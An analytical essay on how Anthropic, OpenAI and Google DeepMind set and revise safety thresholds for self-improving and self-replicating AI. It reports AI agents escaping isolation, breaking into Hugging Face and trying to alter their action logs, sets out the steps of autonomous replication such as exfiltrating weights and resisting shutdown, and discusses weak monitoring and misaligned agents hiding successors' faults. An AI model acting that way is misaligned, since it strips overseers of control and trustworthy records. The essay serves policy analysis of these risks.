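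Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, and more capable AI brings in revenue that pays for more chips. Holding computing constant despite this growth tests whether software alone could sustain an acceleration, which would be the fastest route because it would not depend on manufacturing more chips.

Training also takes time. At r = 1.9, the tenth doubling in the table takes a week, whereas training a leading model from scratch can take three months or more. Developers can improve an existing model without starting again, but nobody knows how much they could improve it that way.

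### Whether the feedback is strong enough yet

The formula for r applies once AI does all the research. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, progress would keep accelerating even today, without further growth in human labour or computing, if the product of three numbers exceeded 1: the return to research, the response of research effort to better AI, and the response of AI capability to better algorithms.

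They set the return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research have both been roughly tripling each year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmark results into a single scale, and estimate its response to better algorithms at 6.5. The response of research effort to better AI must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each additional point on the index has to make research about 15% more productive.

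Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models gained 16 points. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them about four times as productive, a gain of 9% per point. To meet the condition, productivity would have had to rise roughly tenfold. Cunningham and colleagues also think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a person's gain on their own tasks tends to exceed the gain to research as a whole.

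The conclusion that the feedback is still too weak is plausible, but it depends on the estimate of algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. Substituting that figure for theirs, with nothing else changed, would put the return to research at about 2.1 and lower the required gain to about 7% a point, less than the 9% observed. Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation rough and think AI's contribution to research has been increasing. Pistillo and colleagues report METR's estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled, but this does not settle the question either, because AI companies were still adding chips at the time.

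A self-sustaining acceleration could also be brief. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI eliminated the computing needed for that one, the total would fall only by half. Cunningham and colleagues call the resulting burst of progress a "growth spurt" and think these are likely, because AI helps more with some parts of research than with others.

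Full automation might therefore make progress much faster, but the evidence does not show that it would. The agreement among these papers is also weaker evidence than their long author lists suggest, because some of the same people worked on several of them. Whitfill worked on the estimates of r, the analysis of computing limits and the September model, and Eth and Davidson both co-wrote the paper by Chan and colleagues. Still, the case for precautions requires only a substantial chance of acceleration, and Principle 22 itself covers systems that "could" lead to it.

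### Whether safeguards could keep up

If progress became ten times as fast, the field would advance as much during a developer's five-week test of a model as it now does in a year. Legislatures, which often take years to pass a law, would fall much further behind.

However, AI could also speed up testing and safety research. Chan and colleagues accept that attack and defence might keep pace with each other in cybersecurity, where most of the work is digital. But defences often depend on the physical world more than the threats do. AI might help design both a virus and a vaccine, but the virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to each recipient.

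The acceleration might also be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues expect it first in tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics. AI could then become far better at improving its own algorithms without becoming much better at most other work. This would give most of the economy more time to adjust, but it would do less to ease concerns about control, because programming skill helps an AI system break into computers.

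In July 2026, OpenAI gave about 1,200 AI agents a set of cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to alter the records of their actions. Containment failed at the present pace of progress, and faster progress would leave developers less time to find and fix such weaknesses before they had to contain a more capable system.

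Pistillo and colleagues argue that the danger exists even without an intelligence explosion. They calculate from Anthropic's figures that its automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of AI activity a week, and that people review about 50. Reviewing so few could be reasonable if the monitors reliably picked out the worst cases, but the monitors are AI systems too. Pistillo and colleagues worry that a misaligned agent, one pursuing goals its developers did not intend, could make its successors misaligned as well. If Salib is right, an agent would find it hard to pass on its own goals, but it could still do serious harm just by hiding a successor's faults.

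The premise is therefore strongest for laws, institutions and physical defences. Technical testing could keep up if developers can trust AI to do it, but they do not yet know how to make sure that they can.

### Whether measures at a trigger would help

A trigger allows developers to reserve the most expensive precautions for the systems that seem to need them. It has to come early to be useful. At r = 1.9 in the table, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and the fifth takes just over one month. A company that needs three months to secure a model against theft could finish during the first doubling but not during the fifth. Eth and Davidson therefore recommend putting strong technical safeguards in place before AI research is automated, while monitoring for early signs of acceleration.

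Those signs may be hard to recognise. Chan and colleagues admit that the start of an intelligence explosion is hard to define precisely, and most of the relevant data is inside the companies. A developer might also respond to the trigger with tests that do not work. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from ones deliberately trained to be misaligned. This makes containment more valuable than a good test result, because containment can work even if the developer is wrong about a model's goals.

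A developer that stops at the trigger also gives up more as automation advances, because each further step brings a larger gain in speed and a competitor may take it first. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that OpenAI had described how it uses AI to speed up its research while Pachocki, its chief scientist, was saying he hoped the industry would slow down.

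Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to consider requirements for continued development and to prepare ways of checking that competitors keep to any agreement. They acknowledge that slower progress would delay medical cures and other benefits, and that a government could use badly designed rules to hold back every company except one it favoured.

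## Self-replication as a trigger, and why it was downgraded

Principle 22 covers systems that copy themselves as well as systems that improve themselves. The case for controlling self-replication does not depend on an intelligence explosion, because a model could do harm without becoming more capable if thousands of copies of it ran where nobody could shut them down. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each included self-replication in their first frameworks, but by April 2025 all three had removed or demoted it.

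### What replication involves

Evaluators treat autonomous replication as a chain of separate abilities. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, used four of them to build RepliBench, a set of tests it published in 2025:

1. **Obtaining resources.** The model gets money and uses it to rent computing power. Cloud companies usually want a means of payment and sometimes proof of identity.
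2. **Getting the weights out.** The model needs a copy of its own weights. If its developer keeps them private, the model has to get them past the developer's security. If the developer has published them, anyone can download them and this step disappears.
3. **Setting up the copy.** The model installs the weights on the new hardware and starts a working agent there.
4. **Keeping it running.** The copy has to pay its bills, repair faults and survive people's attempts to find it and switch it off.

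The number of copies grows only if each copy produces, on average, more than one successor before someone shuts it down. Starting from 100 copies, an average of 1.2 successors leads to about 620 copies after ten generations, while an average of 0.8 leads to about 11. A model with the same skills could average more or less than one successor, depending on how fast cloud companies close its accounts. Early policies referred to autonomous replication "and adaptation" because copies that cannot respond to countermeasures will probably die out.

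The first tests found that models were far from able to replicate by themselves. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) tested early versions and found them ineffective at doing so. That August, ARC's evaluation team, which later became METR, reported testing four simple agents it had built from language models on 12 tasks relevant to self-replication. The agents completed only the easiest ones. ARC and Anthropic also tested a model similar to Claude 2, and it fell below the level at which Anthropic would have strengthened its safeguards.

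### The first triggers

Anthropic set that level in RSP 1.0, in September 2023. A model could reach AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) in two ways, by substantially raising the risk of catastrophic misuse or by showing early signs of replication. For the second, Anthropic did not wait for a model that could complete the whole chain. It planned to test simpler tasks, each of which would take a competent expert 2 to 8 hours, and listed five as placeholders. In general terms, the model had to:

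- imitate an online service in order to collect its users' access keys
- write a program, directed by a language model, that spreads across barely protected test machines
- retrain a small open model so that it misbehaves on cue
- break into a test server through a planted flaw
- add a feature to an open-source web program.

The model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and it met the threshold if it passed at least half the tasks. With five tasks, it had to pass three, so three successes in fifty attempts could be enough. A model with a 10% success rate on a task would have about a 65% chance of passing it. Anthropic set the threshold low on purpose because it expected that someone could easily improve such a model, and it wanted a model to meet the threshold before it became dangerous. It also planned to test a version trained to be as helpful as possible, so that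 refusals would not hide an ability.

This solved one problem with Principle 22. Anthropic tested what a model could do, so it didn't matter whether anyone had designed the model to copy itself.

The tasks, however, were only loosely connected with replication. Only one, the spreading program, involved making copies, and it copied only the software that controls the agent. Each copy still sent its requests to Anthropic's servers, so the weights never moved and Anthropic could in principle have stopped every copy by refusing to answer. Where a task needed a cloud account, the evaluators supplied one with money in it, so the model never had to earn any. The last task was ordinary programming. The think tank IAPS made a related objection in *Responsible Scaling*, pointing out that the pass mark, which Anthropic used again for Claude 3, was difficult to translate into a level of risk to society.

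Anthropic thought a model at this level would be unlikely to get past even simple security or survive in the real world. It worried mainly that someone would steal the weights and use the model as a weapon, and it saw only a small risk that later techniques might enable a stolen model to survive and spread by itself. ASL-3 therefore required security that could stop most non-state attackers, stricter testing before release, and monitoring of internal use.

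Anthropic left actual self-replication for higher levels it had not yet defined. Its early guess at ASL-4 included a model that could replicate and avoid shutdown indefinitely unless people made a concerted effort to stop it. A model that could survive even that effort might belong at a higher level.

OpenAI (2023) set its main trigger close to that guess. Its "model autonomy" category had four levels. A model reached Medium if it could carry out varied chains of actions and acquire resources, such as by starting a rented server or completing a paid freelance job. It reached Critical if it could "profitably survive and replicate in the wild" with minimal instruction, copy itself out past prevailing security, or do AI research without people. OpenAI reasoned that such a model would be very difficult to control and might adapt to attempts to shut it down. Its rules at the time barred further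 development of any model that was still at Critical after safeguards.

Google DeepMind (2024) defined "Autonomy level 1" as a model's ability to acquire resources and use them to run and sustain additional copies of itself on rented hardware. This was the closest any clause in the three frameworks came to the principle's "rapidly increasing quantity", although it did not specify a speed either. In a footnote, Google DeepMind described the category as covering potential misuse, meaning that a person would use such a model to do harm. The company had drawn up several levels of security and deployment measures but had not yet matched them to particular thresholds, so the contents of the response plan for a model that reached Autonomy level 1 were still undecided. The matter did not seem urgent, since Google DeepMind's (2024) announcement called the risks in the framework "beyond the reach of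 present-day models".

### The downgrades

In October 2024 Anthropic turned its self-replication trigger into a "checkpoint", which a model reaches when it can do a wide range of advanced software engineering tasks by itself. Such tasks could be precursors to replication or automated AI research. Anthropic kept the requirement that the tasks take an expert 2 to 8 hours, but dropped the task list and the pass mark. Reaching the checkpoint no longer triggered stronger safeguards automatically. Instead, Anthropic would test the model further and publish an update on its progress, and it aimed to have ASL-3 security in place or nearly so by then. A new threshold for AI research became a trigger for stronger safeguards.

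Anthropic explained in the changelog that it had used replication as a trigger because it wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats. It now believed that replication abilities, "at the levels we initially considered", did not require ASL-3. It did not publish the analysis behind this change.

A reader who commented on Anthropic's announcement found this change unsettling. The reader wrote that the ability to self-replicate was already worrying, while AI that can do AI research might be catastrophic, and asked why Anthropic had moved the trigger to the more dangerous ability. The reader also complained that Anthropic had not explained the change. This is slightly overstated, since the changelog has two sentences about it, but they give a conclusion without evidence.

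There is little sign that Anthropic changed the rule because a model was about to trigger it. The company reported that, according to its tests, its models were still sufficiently far from the thresholds. It also admitted that it had replaced the published placeholder tests with others it considered more accurate, and that the policy had been unclear about how to record such changes. Outsiders therefore had to rely on Anthropic's own account of how far away the threshold was.

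Google DeepMind dropped its autonomy level in version 2.0 of the FSF, dated 4 February 2025, less than nine months after introducing it. The company explained in a footnote to its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) that most of the advanced risk now came under its section on misalignment. For misuse, its threat models suggested that no extra deployment measures were necessary and that security at level 2 of the five-level scale for model weights from RAND, a research institute, would be adequate. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) does not list the removal among the key changes.

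The first half of the explanation is weak. In version 1.0 the category was about misuse, while the new section deals with models that deliberately undermine human control. Its two thresholds measure whether a model understands its situation and can act stealthily enough to get around its overseers, not whether it can pay for a server or keep a copy running. A model that is bad at deceiving its developer might still replicate well for a criminal who had stolen it.

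That leaves the judgement that ordinary security is enough to deal with the criminal. Google DeepMind did not treat replication as trivial on its own scale, since it recommended the same security level 2 for models that could help an attacker cause mass casualties with a biological weapon. But it kept the biological threshold, so it still has to look for that ability and review its safeguards before a general release. It no longer has to do either for replication. The autonomy category was still absent from version 3.1, published on 17 April 2026. The newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* lists that version's coverage as misuse through weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, as well as AI research and misalignment.

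In April 2025, OpenAI split "model autonomy" into three parts in its *Preparedness Framework*. Self-improvement became a Tracked Category, with thresholds and required safeguards. Replication became a Research Category, as did long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without direction. OpenAI promised to study the threat from both, work on tests, and publish summaries where feasible. It explained that the threat models were "not yet sufficiently mature" for tracking.

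OpenAI tracks an ability only if the risk meets five criteria. The ability must have a plausible route to harm, and tests must be able to measure it. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be harm that people could not already cause with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

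OpenAI did not specify which of the five criteria replication fails. Severity is a likely candidate, because a copy that only pays for its own server harms nobody until it does something else. Measurability is another, because no short test can show how long a population of copies would survive. But replication seems to meet the last criterion better than most capabilities do, because there might be no way to recall copies running on the machines of dozens of companies in different countries.

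OpenAI also narrowed the definition. The model must now be able to survive, replicate, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit illegal acts that together cause severe harm, all without relying on abilities that OpenAI tracks elsewhere. A model that broke into computers to house its copies would therefore come under cybersecurity. That is reasonable for such a model, since the cybersecurity threshold accounts for models that could get around OpenAI's sandboxes and monitoring, and it calls for safeguards against misaligned models in large-scale internal use. But it doesn't cover a model that supports its copies by fraud or paid work. The only response OpenAI lists to finding one is to make replication a Tracked Category.

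### What models can do now

The three companies withdrew their triggers while models were rapidly getting better at the individual steps of self-replication. RepliBench tests these steps with 86 tasks in 20 groups. The best model in the 2025 tests was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released four months after removing its trigger. In 15 of the 20 groups, the model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. On the hardest versions of the tasks, it had such a chance in 9 groups.

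Those figures are loosely comparable to the threshold in RSP 1.0, where Anthropic also counted one success in ten tries and set the threshold at half the tasks. By that standard, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was above the threshold on the full set and just below it on the hardest versions. The comparison is loose because the tasks differ, and RepliBench's are much closer to actual replication.

Models could rent servers, write programs that spread, and get weights out past simple security. They struggled mainly with identity checks and with setting up agents that would keep working for a long time. The institute concluded that the models it tested did not pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving quickly.

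The institute later reported that success on such component tasks had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years. It cautioned that success in controlled tests does not mean a model could replicate under real-world conditions. One reason is that replication requires every step to succeed. If a model had a 60% chance at each of the four steps, and the chances were independent, it would complete the whole chain only 13% of the time. The true figure could be higher because a model can retry steps that are easy to repeat, or lower because a failed attempt may alert someone. Test environments also lack real-world defenses such as fraud checks on customers.

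The 60% figure describes models from 2025, and today's models are very likely better. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 showed some of the skills a system would need to avoid being switched off. Those skills are only part of what self-replication requires, and the incident is not evidence that the agents could have paid for copies of themselves or kept them running for months.

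### Whether the downgrade was right

Anthropic was right to retire the 2023 test. Leading models can now reportedly handle tasks longer than the 2-to-8-hour tasks it used, so it would flag all of them, including those that could not keep themselves running for a week on a rented server. Keeping the test would also have led to much the same security in practice, since Anthropic commits in RSP 3.4 to maintaining its ASL-3 protections because of the risk from chemical and biological weapons.

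This argument applies only to the low level that Anthropic first chose. Anthropic wrote that abilities "at the levels we initially considered" did not require ASL-3, which left open what should happen at a higher level. In October 2024 it still named replication as an ability that might later deserve attention similar to that given to AI research. The thresholds in RSP 3.4 concern chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research, and none is defined by the ability to replicate. Anthropic removed an overly sensitive trigger without substituting a better one, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind removed triggers that were already set close to the complete ability.

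A defender of the companies could answer that a model would cross other thresholds first. A model that can earn money, get past a company's security and survive attempts to find it and shut it down would probably have reached a threshold for cyberattacks or AI research long before. Strong protection for the weights also helps stop both thieves and the model itself from copying them. This is a good answer for a model whose weights are secret, and it may be what the companies believe.

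This answer has two weaknesses. First, none of the companies has shown that the abilities arrive in that order, and RepliBench found models strong at some steps and weak at others, which makes the order hard to predict. Second, the answer doesn't address a model whose weights are already public or stolen. The hardest security barrier is then gone, and the risk depends on whether the model can pay its own running costs and stay hidden. Google DeepMind described this situation in 2024, warning that such a model might be especially difficult to constrain in the hands of well-equipped attackers.

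OpenAI's reason, that the threat models are immature, can support the opposite policy. In 2023 Anthropic was just as unsure about the threat and set a provisional trigger because of it. That seems the better response to a harm that might be irreversible, provided the trigger is set in the right place. A developer could set it at the point where a model completes the whole chain in a closed environment and keeps its copies running for several weeks while a team of defenders tries to remove them. As long as no model can do this, the threshold would require little of the developer beyond running the test.

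## Thresholds for AI that can replace researchers

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all dropped self-replication as a trigger but kept AI research. They define the AI research trigger partly by the speed of AI progress and partly by a replacement threshold, which a model reaches when it can do a stated amount of human researchers' work.

Principle 22 did not specify which abilities count as self-improvement. A replacement threshold defines them as the abilities needed to do a researcher's job. This is practical because a company knows what its researchers do and what they cost. But a job involves many tasks, and a model may do most of them far better than a person while failing at the rest. The companies' thresholds differ mainly in whose job they refer to and how much of it the model has to do.

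### The clauses and their revisions

Anthropic started by comparing models with a junior employee. In version 2.1 of its RSP, from March 2025, it set a threshold, AI R&D-4, for models that could "fully automate" an "entry-level, remote-only" research job at the company. A remote-only researcher does everything through a computer, which makes the comparison with a model fair. The standard is lower because an entry-level researcher still gets guidance from senior colleagues, but a model that could do only nine-tenths of the job would not meet it.

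Under the current version, 3.4, Anthropic will consider its threshold met if its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The threshold is also met if AI progress doubles in speed and automated research is a plausible cause. A model that could do everything a new recruit does but not decide what the company should study next would have met the 2025 threshold, but does not meet the current one.

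The cost limit excludes models that could do the research only at a price nobody would pay. If a researcher costs $1 million a year in salary and overheads, a model that does the same work for up to $5 million qualifies. A model that needs $10 million does not, but it would qualify without any improvement if computing became half as expensive.

Cost is probably not the main obstacle. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI researchers at the 90th percentile of AI use each use more than $7,000 worth of AI output a day at customer prices. That is more than $1.75 million each over 250 working days, and these researchers are still doing their own jobs.

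Anthropic recognises that its new threshold is high, and writes in the policy that it may be sensible to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure, with less demanding protections. AI R&D-4 was an earlier threshold of this kind, though it proved hard to measure.

OpenAI uses two levels. A model reaches High if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what those researchers could do in 2024. A model can reach High without replacing any researchers, but the level belongs with the replacement thresholds because OpenAI measures the model's effect by comparing it to the work of a human assistant. The 2024 comparison also gives the threshold a fixed baseline, which Principle 22 lacks.

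A model reaches Critical if it can recursively self-improve, which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI research. One sign is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", and the other is a large, lasting increase in the speed of progress. OpenAI calls the agent a leading indicator because it could appear before progress accelerates. "Superhuman" is hard to apply because a model might surpass every scientist at designing experiments but be mediocre at spotting a promising problem. In 2023, OpenAI's Critical level included any model that could do AI research without people. Under the present wording, it is unclear whether a model that only matched a good scientist would count.

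Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework (FSF), in 2024, described a model that could automate the whole process of AI research at a fraction of the cost of human labour. Version 3.1 defines "ML R&D automation level 1" (ML stands for machine learning) as the ability to automate all the work that "any team of researchers at Google" does to make AI more capable, at roughly comparable cost. A model therefore no longer has to be much cheaper than human researchers to meet the threshold. The company is concerned that someone with such a model and enough computing power could soon reach capabilities far beyond those its other thresholds describe.

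"Any team" could mean that the model can automate at least one team or that it can automate whichever team someone picks, and these readings set very different thresholds. The wording allows both, but the second fits better with the danger Google DeepMind describes, since automating one small team that cleans training data would hardly put the rest of AI within reach.

### A model that codes but chooses no questions

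A model could write, run and repair all of a company's research code at an ordinary price while people still choose every research question. Something like this already exists. OpenAI sorted its agents' work into six phases of research, from choosing directions to communicating findings. Help Net Security reports that researchers used agents more across these phases between January and August 2026, but that high-level planning remained rare.

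Whether a model meets the threshold is least certain for AI R&D-4. A new researcher often receives a question from someone senior, so a model that never chooses its own questions could still do the job. It has probably met the threshold if it can decide what to try after an experiment fails and notice when a result is too good to be true, but it has not if people have to do those things for it.

A model that could replace every research engineer but not the research scientists would clearly not meet Anthropic's current clause, which includes both. Automating 90% of the work could make research ten times as fast without replacing the company's staff. Anthropic relies on its clause about speed to cover that situation. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company also invoked the speed clause when it declared its threshold met on 10 November.

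The model very likely reaches OpenAI's High level, since research engineers mostly build what others have thought of. But OpenAI defines High by a model's impact, which would be smaller if half the researchers ignored the model, even though its abilities would be the same. The model does not reach Critical, because OpenAI's research is not fully automated if people still choose the questions.

Whether the model meets the threshold in Google DeepMind's clause depends on the meaning of "any". The model could automate a team that only implements other people's designs, but not a team that sets its own direction. It therefore meets the threshold if "any" means at least one team, but not if it means every team.

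| Threshold | Human work it refers to | Cost limit | Does the coding model reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, AI R&D-4 (2025) | One entry-level, remote-only researcher | None stated | Perhaps, if it can also judge results |
| Anthropic, RSP 3.4 (2026) | All research scientists and research engineers | Within a factor of five | No |
| OpenAI, High | A mid-career engineer assisting every researcher | None stated | Very likely |
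| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research scientist | None stated | No |
| Google DeepMind, automation level 1 | Any team working on AI capabilities | Roughly comparable | Only if one team is enough |

OpenAI's High level is the most useful of the five for a model like this one, because it takes effect while people still direct the work. The current Anthropic clause and OpenAI's Critical level take effect when little is left to automate, and by then the company may have had years of very fast research.

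### Benchmarks and internal tasks

The easiest way to test a model's research skill is to give it the same task as an expert and compare their scores. METR's *RE-Bench* (2024) contains seven machine-learning tasks, such as making a program run faster or predicting how a model will behave at a larger size. METR had 61 experts attempt them in eight-hour sessions. With two hours per attempt, the best AI agents of 2024 scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the agents, and with 32 hours in total, they scored twice as high.

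Models have improved a good deal since. In February 2026 Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro had cut the running time of a training script in one of these tasks from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human reference solution. Its average score across the tasks was still below the company's alert threshold, which is set lower than a CCL to warn that a model might reach that CCL before the next full assessment.

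Benchmarks like this probably make models look closer to replacing researchers than they are. Each task comes with a clear goal, a score that a computer can calculate, and a working program to start from. Much of a researcher's job is turning vague problems into tasks like these. A model can also make hundreds of attempts and keep the best one, which works only when there is a reliable way to identify the best.

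Companies also test models on private tasks based on their own work. One of Anthropic's tasks is to speed up a program that trains a small language model. Anthropic expected a skilled person to need four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast. According to the system cards it publishes with new models, Claude Opus 4 made the program 2.9 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged 52 times as fast in April 2026.

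The comparison with a person stops being informative above a gain of about fourfold. A 52-fold gain shows the model is extremely good at this kind of work, but it doesn't mean the model equals 13 researchers. If a later model achieved a 100-fold gain, Anthropic would learn almost nothing new about whether it could do a junior researcher's job. OpenAI has tried to test models on more realistic difficulties by using 20 problems that each delayed one of its major projects for at least a day. Outsiders cannot repeat tests built on private work, so they have to trust the company's choice of problems and its grading.

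### Anthropic's difficulty in February 2026

Under RSP 2.1, Anthropic could rule out AI R&D-4 by using the checkpoint that had replaced its self-replication trigger. A model that failed the checkpoint's two-to-eight-hour software tasks could not replace a junior researcher either. If a model passed them, Anthropic had to judge directly whether it could do a junior researcher's whole job. Anthropic had promised to act as though a model had crossed the threshold if the company could not show otherwise.

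On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold. It added that ruling this out confidently was increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Because of this doubt, it published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, as it had promised to do for every later model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain how it had dealt with the risk of misaligned goals. It gave much of that explanation in the sabotage report without having to declare that the model had crossed the threshold.

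Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy and dropped AI R&D-4. The new threshold is harder to measure, because it depends on whether models could substitute for several hundred people rather than one. That weakens the otherwise fair argument for dropping a threshold that nobody can measure. But Anthropic's models were much further from meeting the new clause on replacing researchers than the old one, so for a while the company could again say confidently that they hadn't met it.

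### Staff surveys

Anthropic based its judgement on Opus 4.6 mainly on a survey of its own staff. According to the model's system card, Opus 4.6 scored too well on most of the company's automated tests for them to be informative any longer. Anthropic therefore asked 16 employees whether the model, with better tools, could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. In the end, none thought it could. Some had first said yes, but when Anthropic followed up, they either had been thinking of an easier threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection.

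These employees knew the job and used the model every day, so their opinion is worth having. But there were only 16 of them, and they worked for a company that would face extra duties if they said yes. Going back only to those who said yes also biases the result toward no, even if every correction was honest. Anthropic could have questioned the people who said no just as closely.

In other surveys, staff estimate how much faster AI makes them. METR spent 11 weeks investigating research at Anthropic and published its results on 5 November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees who used the company's most capable internal model estimated, on average, that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR collected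 the answers in interviews and informal polls on Slack, a workplace chat service, where enthusiasts may be more likely to reply.

People are also poor judges of their own speed. In a randomised trial in 2025, METR had 16 experienced programmers complete real tasks, some with AI and some without. They took 19% longer with AI but believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. The tools dated from early 2025, so the result can't be used to judge how today's models affect programmers' speed, but it shows that an honest estimate can be wrong even about whether AI helped.

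The 12-fold figure is hard to reconcile with METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had only about doubled, unless AI speeds up only some research tasks. If people did those tasks 12 times as fast and everything else at the old speed, research as a whole would go twice as fast, provided the faster tasks had originally taken up about 55% of the time. Both numbers could then be right, with AI acting as a very good assistant to researchers. METR also found that most of the acceleration came from people using AI as an assistant, though it saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

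A reviewer who sees the same evidence may still disagree with the company. METR had extensive access to private data when it examined Anthropic's August 2026 report on the risks of its models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

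### Shares of code and of research

Some measures come from records of the work rather than from people's memory. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its software in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025.

The share of code written by AI is much weaker evidence of replacement than it seems. If engineers write as much code as before and AI adds four lines for each of theirs, the AI share is 80% even though nobody has been replaced. AI may also write code that no person would have bothered to write, such as a script to chart an experiment that had already failed. The share also leaves out the parts of research that produce no code, which are the parts that are hardest for models.

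In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a research automation index, an attempt to measure directly how much of AI research AI itself performs and to show the public the result. The index gives the share of the work that Claude "leads" under high-level human supervision. That share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August.

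This index is the closest published number to a replacement threshold, and it has risen strikingly fast, but it has two weaknesses. First, Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the index would be inflated if Claude tended to overstate its own contribution, and a newer model might rate the same project differently from an older one. Second, any such share depends on how the raters divide research into pieces and how much weight they give each piece. For example, a month spent deciding which model to build and an afternoon of cleaning data could each count as one item.

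People hand over the easiest projects first, so the remaining 74% is probably a different kind of work from the first 26%. The rise since February therefore doesn't show when the index might approach 100%, as Anthropic's replacement clause would require. Anthropic plans to place independent evaluators inside the company to monitor these numbers, which would help address the concern about self-rating.

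### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met a goal set the previous autumn, to develop an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions and experiment with less human supervision.

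OpenAI concluded from its own measurements that it had an AI research "intern". The Preparedness Framework does not use that term, and the announcement had no consequences under it. The claim would have mattered more under Anthropic's 2025 wording, because someone who completes well-defined tasks under direction is not far from an entry-level researcher. But a human intern is usually expected to work for a week without someone having to step in, and Help Net Security reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours.

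OpenAI supported its claim by measuring effort. In June, agents in its research organisation were still putting in less effort than people, but by mid-August the organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour. Kahn describes this figure as more than three days of research output for each human day. That goes further than OpenAI did, because an agent can spend a day's effort on an approach that produces no useful results.

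The count of effort is still relevant to OpenAI's High level. One assistant for every researcher would add one workday per human workday, and OpenAI had reached about three times that amount by August. It was unclear whether a day of an agent's work is worth a day of a good mid-career engineer's. OpenAI answered that with a judgement about quality, which the count can't be used to check.

### AI research on unpublished questions

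The most direct test is to have AI carry out a research project and ask experts to judge the result. Kirgis and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, published in July. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions from two papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers were not yet public, so the agents could not have seen the answers in training.

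The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to check whether the outcome depended on the model, and got a similar result.

These agents are a real example of the model that can code but doesn't choose research questions, and they show that such a model can have other weaknesses. They were given a good question and could write and run whatever they needed. They completed the engineering, but not the scientific work needed to produce research an expert would accept.

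Two projects are too few for a general conclusion, and the original authors may have preferred answers that resembled their own. Developers have also released stronger models since July. But the method avoids most of the problems with the other tests. The tasks have no automatic score for a model to optimize, and nobody has to estimate their own productivity. An AI company has hundreds of unpublished questions and the people who know them best. It could run the same test on a much larger scale and mix in human work so that the judges would not know whether a person or an AI had produced each answer.

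### The newest models

Google DeepMind assessed Gemini 4 Argon against its CCLs in October 2026. There is no known announcement that Argon or any other Google model has reached the automation level. To decide whether a model has reached it, the company does not have to rely on benchmarks and may also use data on how much its models have sped up its own work. It can do this because it does not expect any other group to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does. For weapons and cyberattacks, it has to allow for outsiders who work harder than its own testers to get dangerous help from a model.

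That reasoning is sound, and it would apply equally to Anthropic and OpenAI. Evidence from real use avoids the artificial tidiness of benchmark tasks, but it arrives late, because a company learns what a model does for its researchers only after they start using it. Tests before internal use therefore still matter, even if they are cruder.

OpenAI has gone further than Google by declaring that a model reached its High threshold for AI self-improvement. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the company's system card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and reports that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the threshold, while its companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol, does not. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model at that level to be available outside the company. OpenAI had therefore not placed GPT-6 Astra at that level when it began releasing that model in early September, three days before it announced its research intern. An unreleased model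 could have reached the threshold earlier, since the claim covers only models available outside the company.

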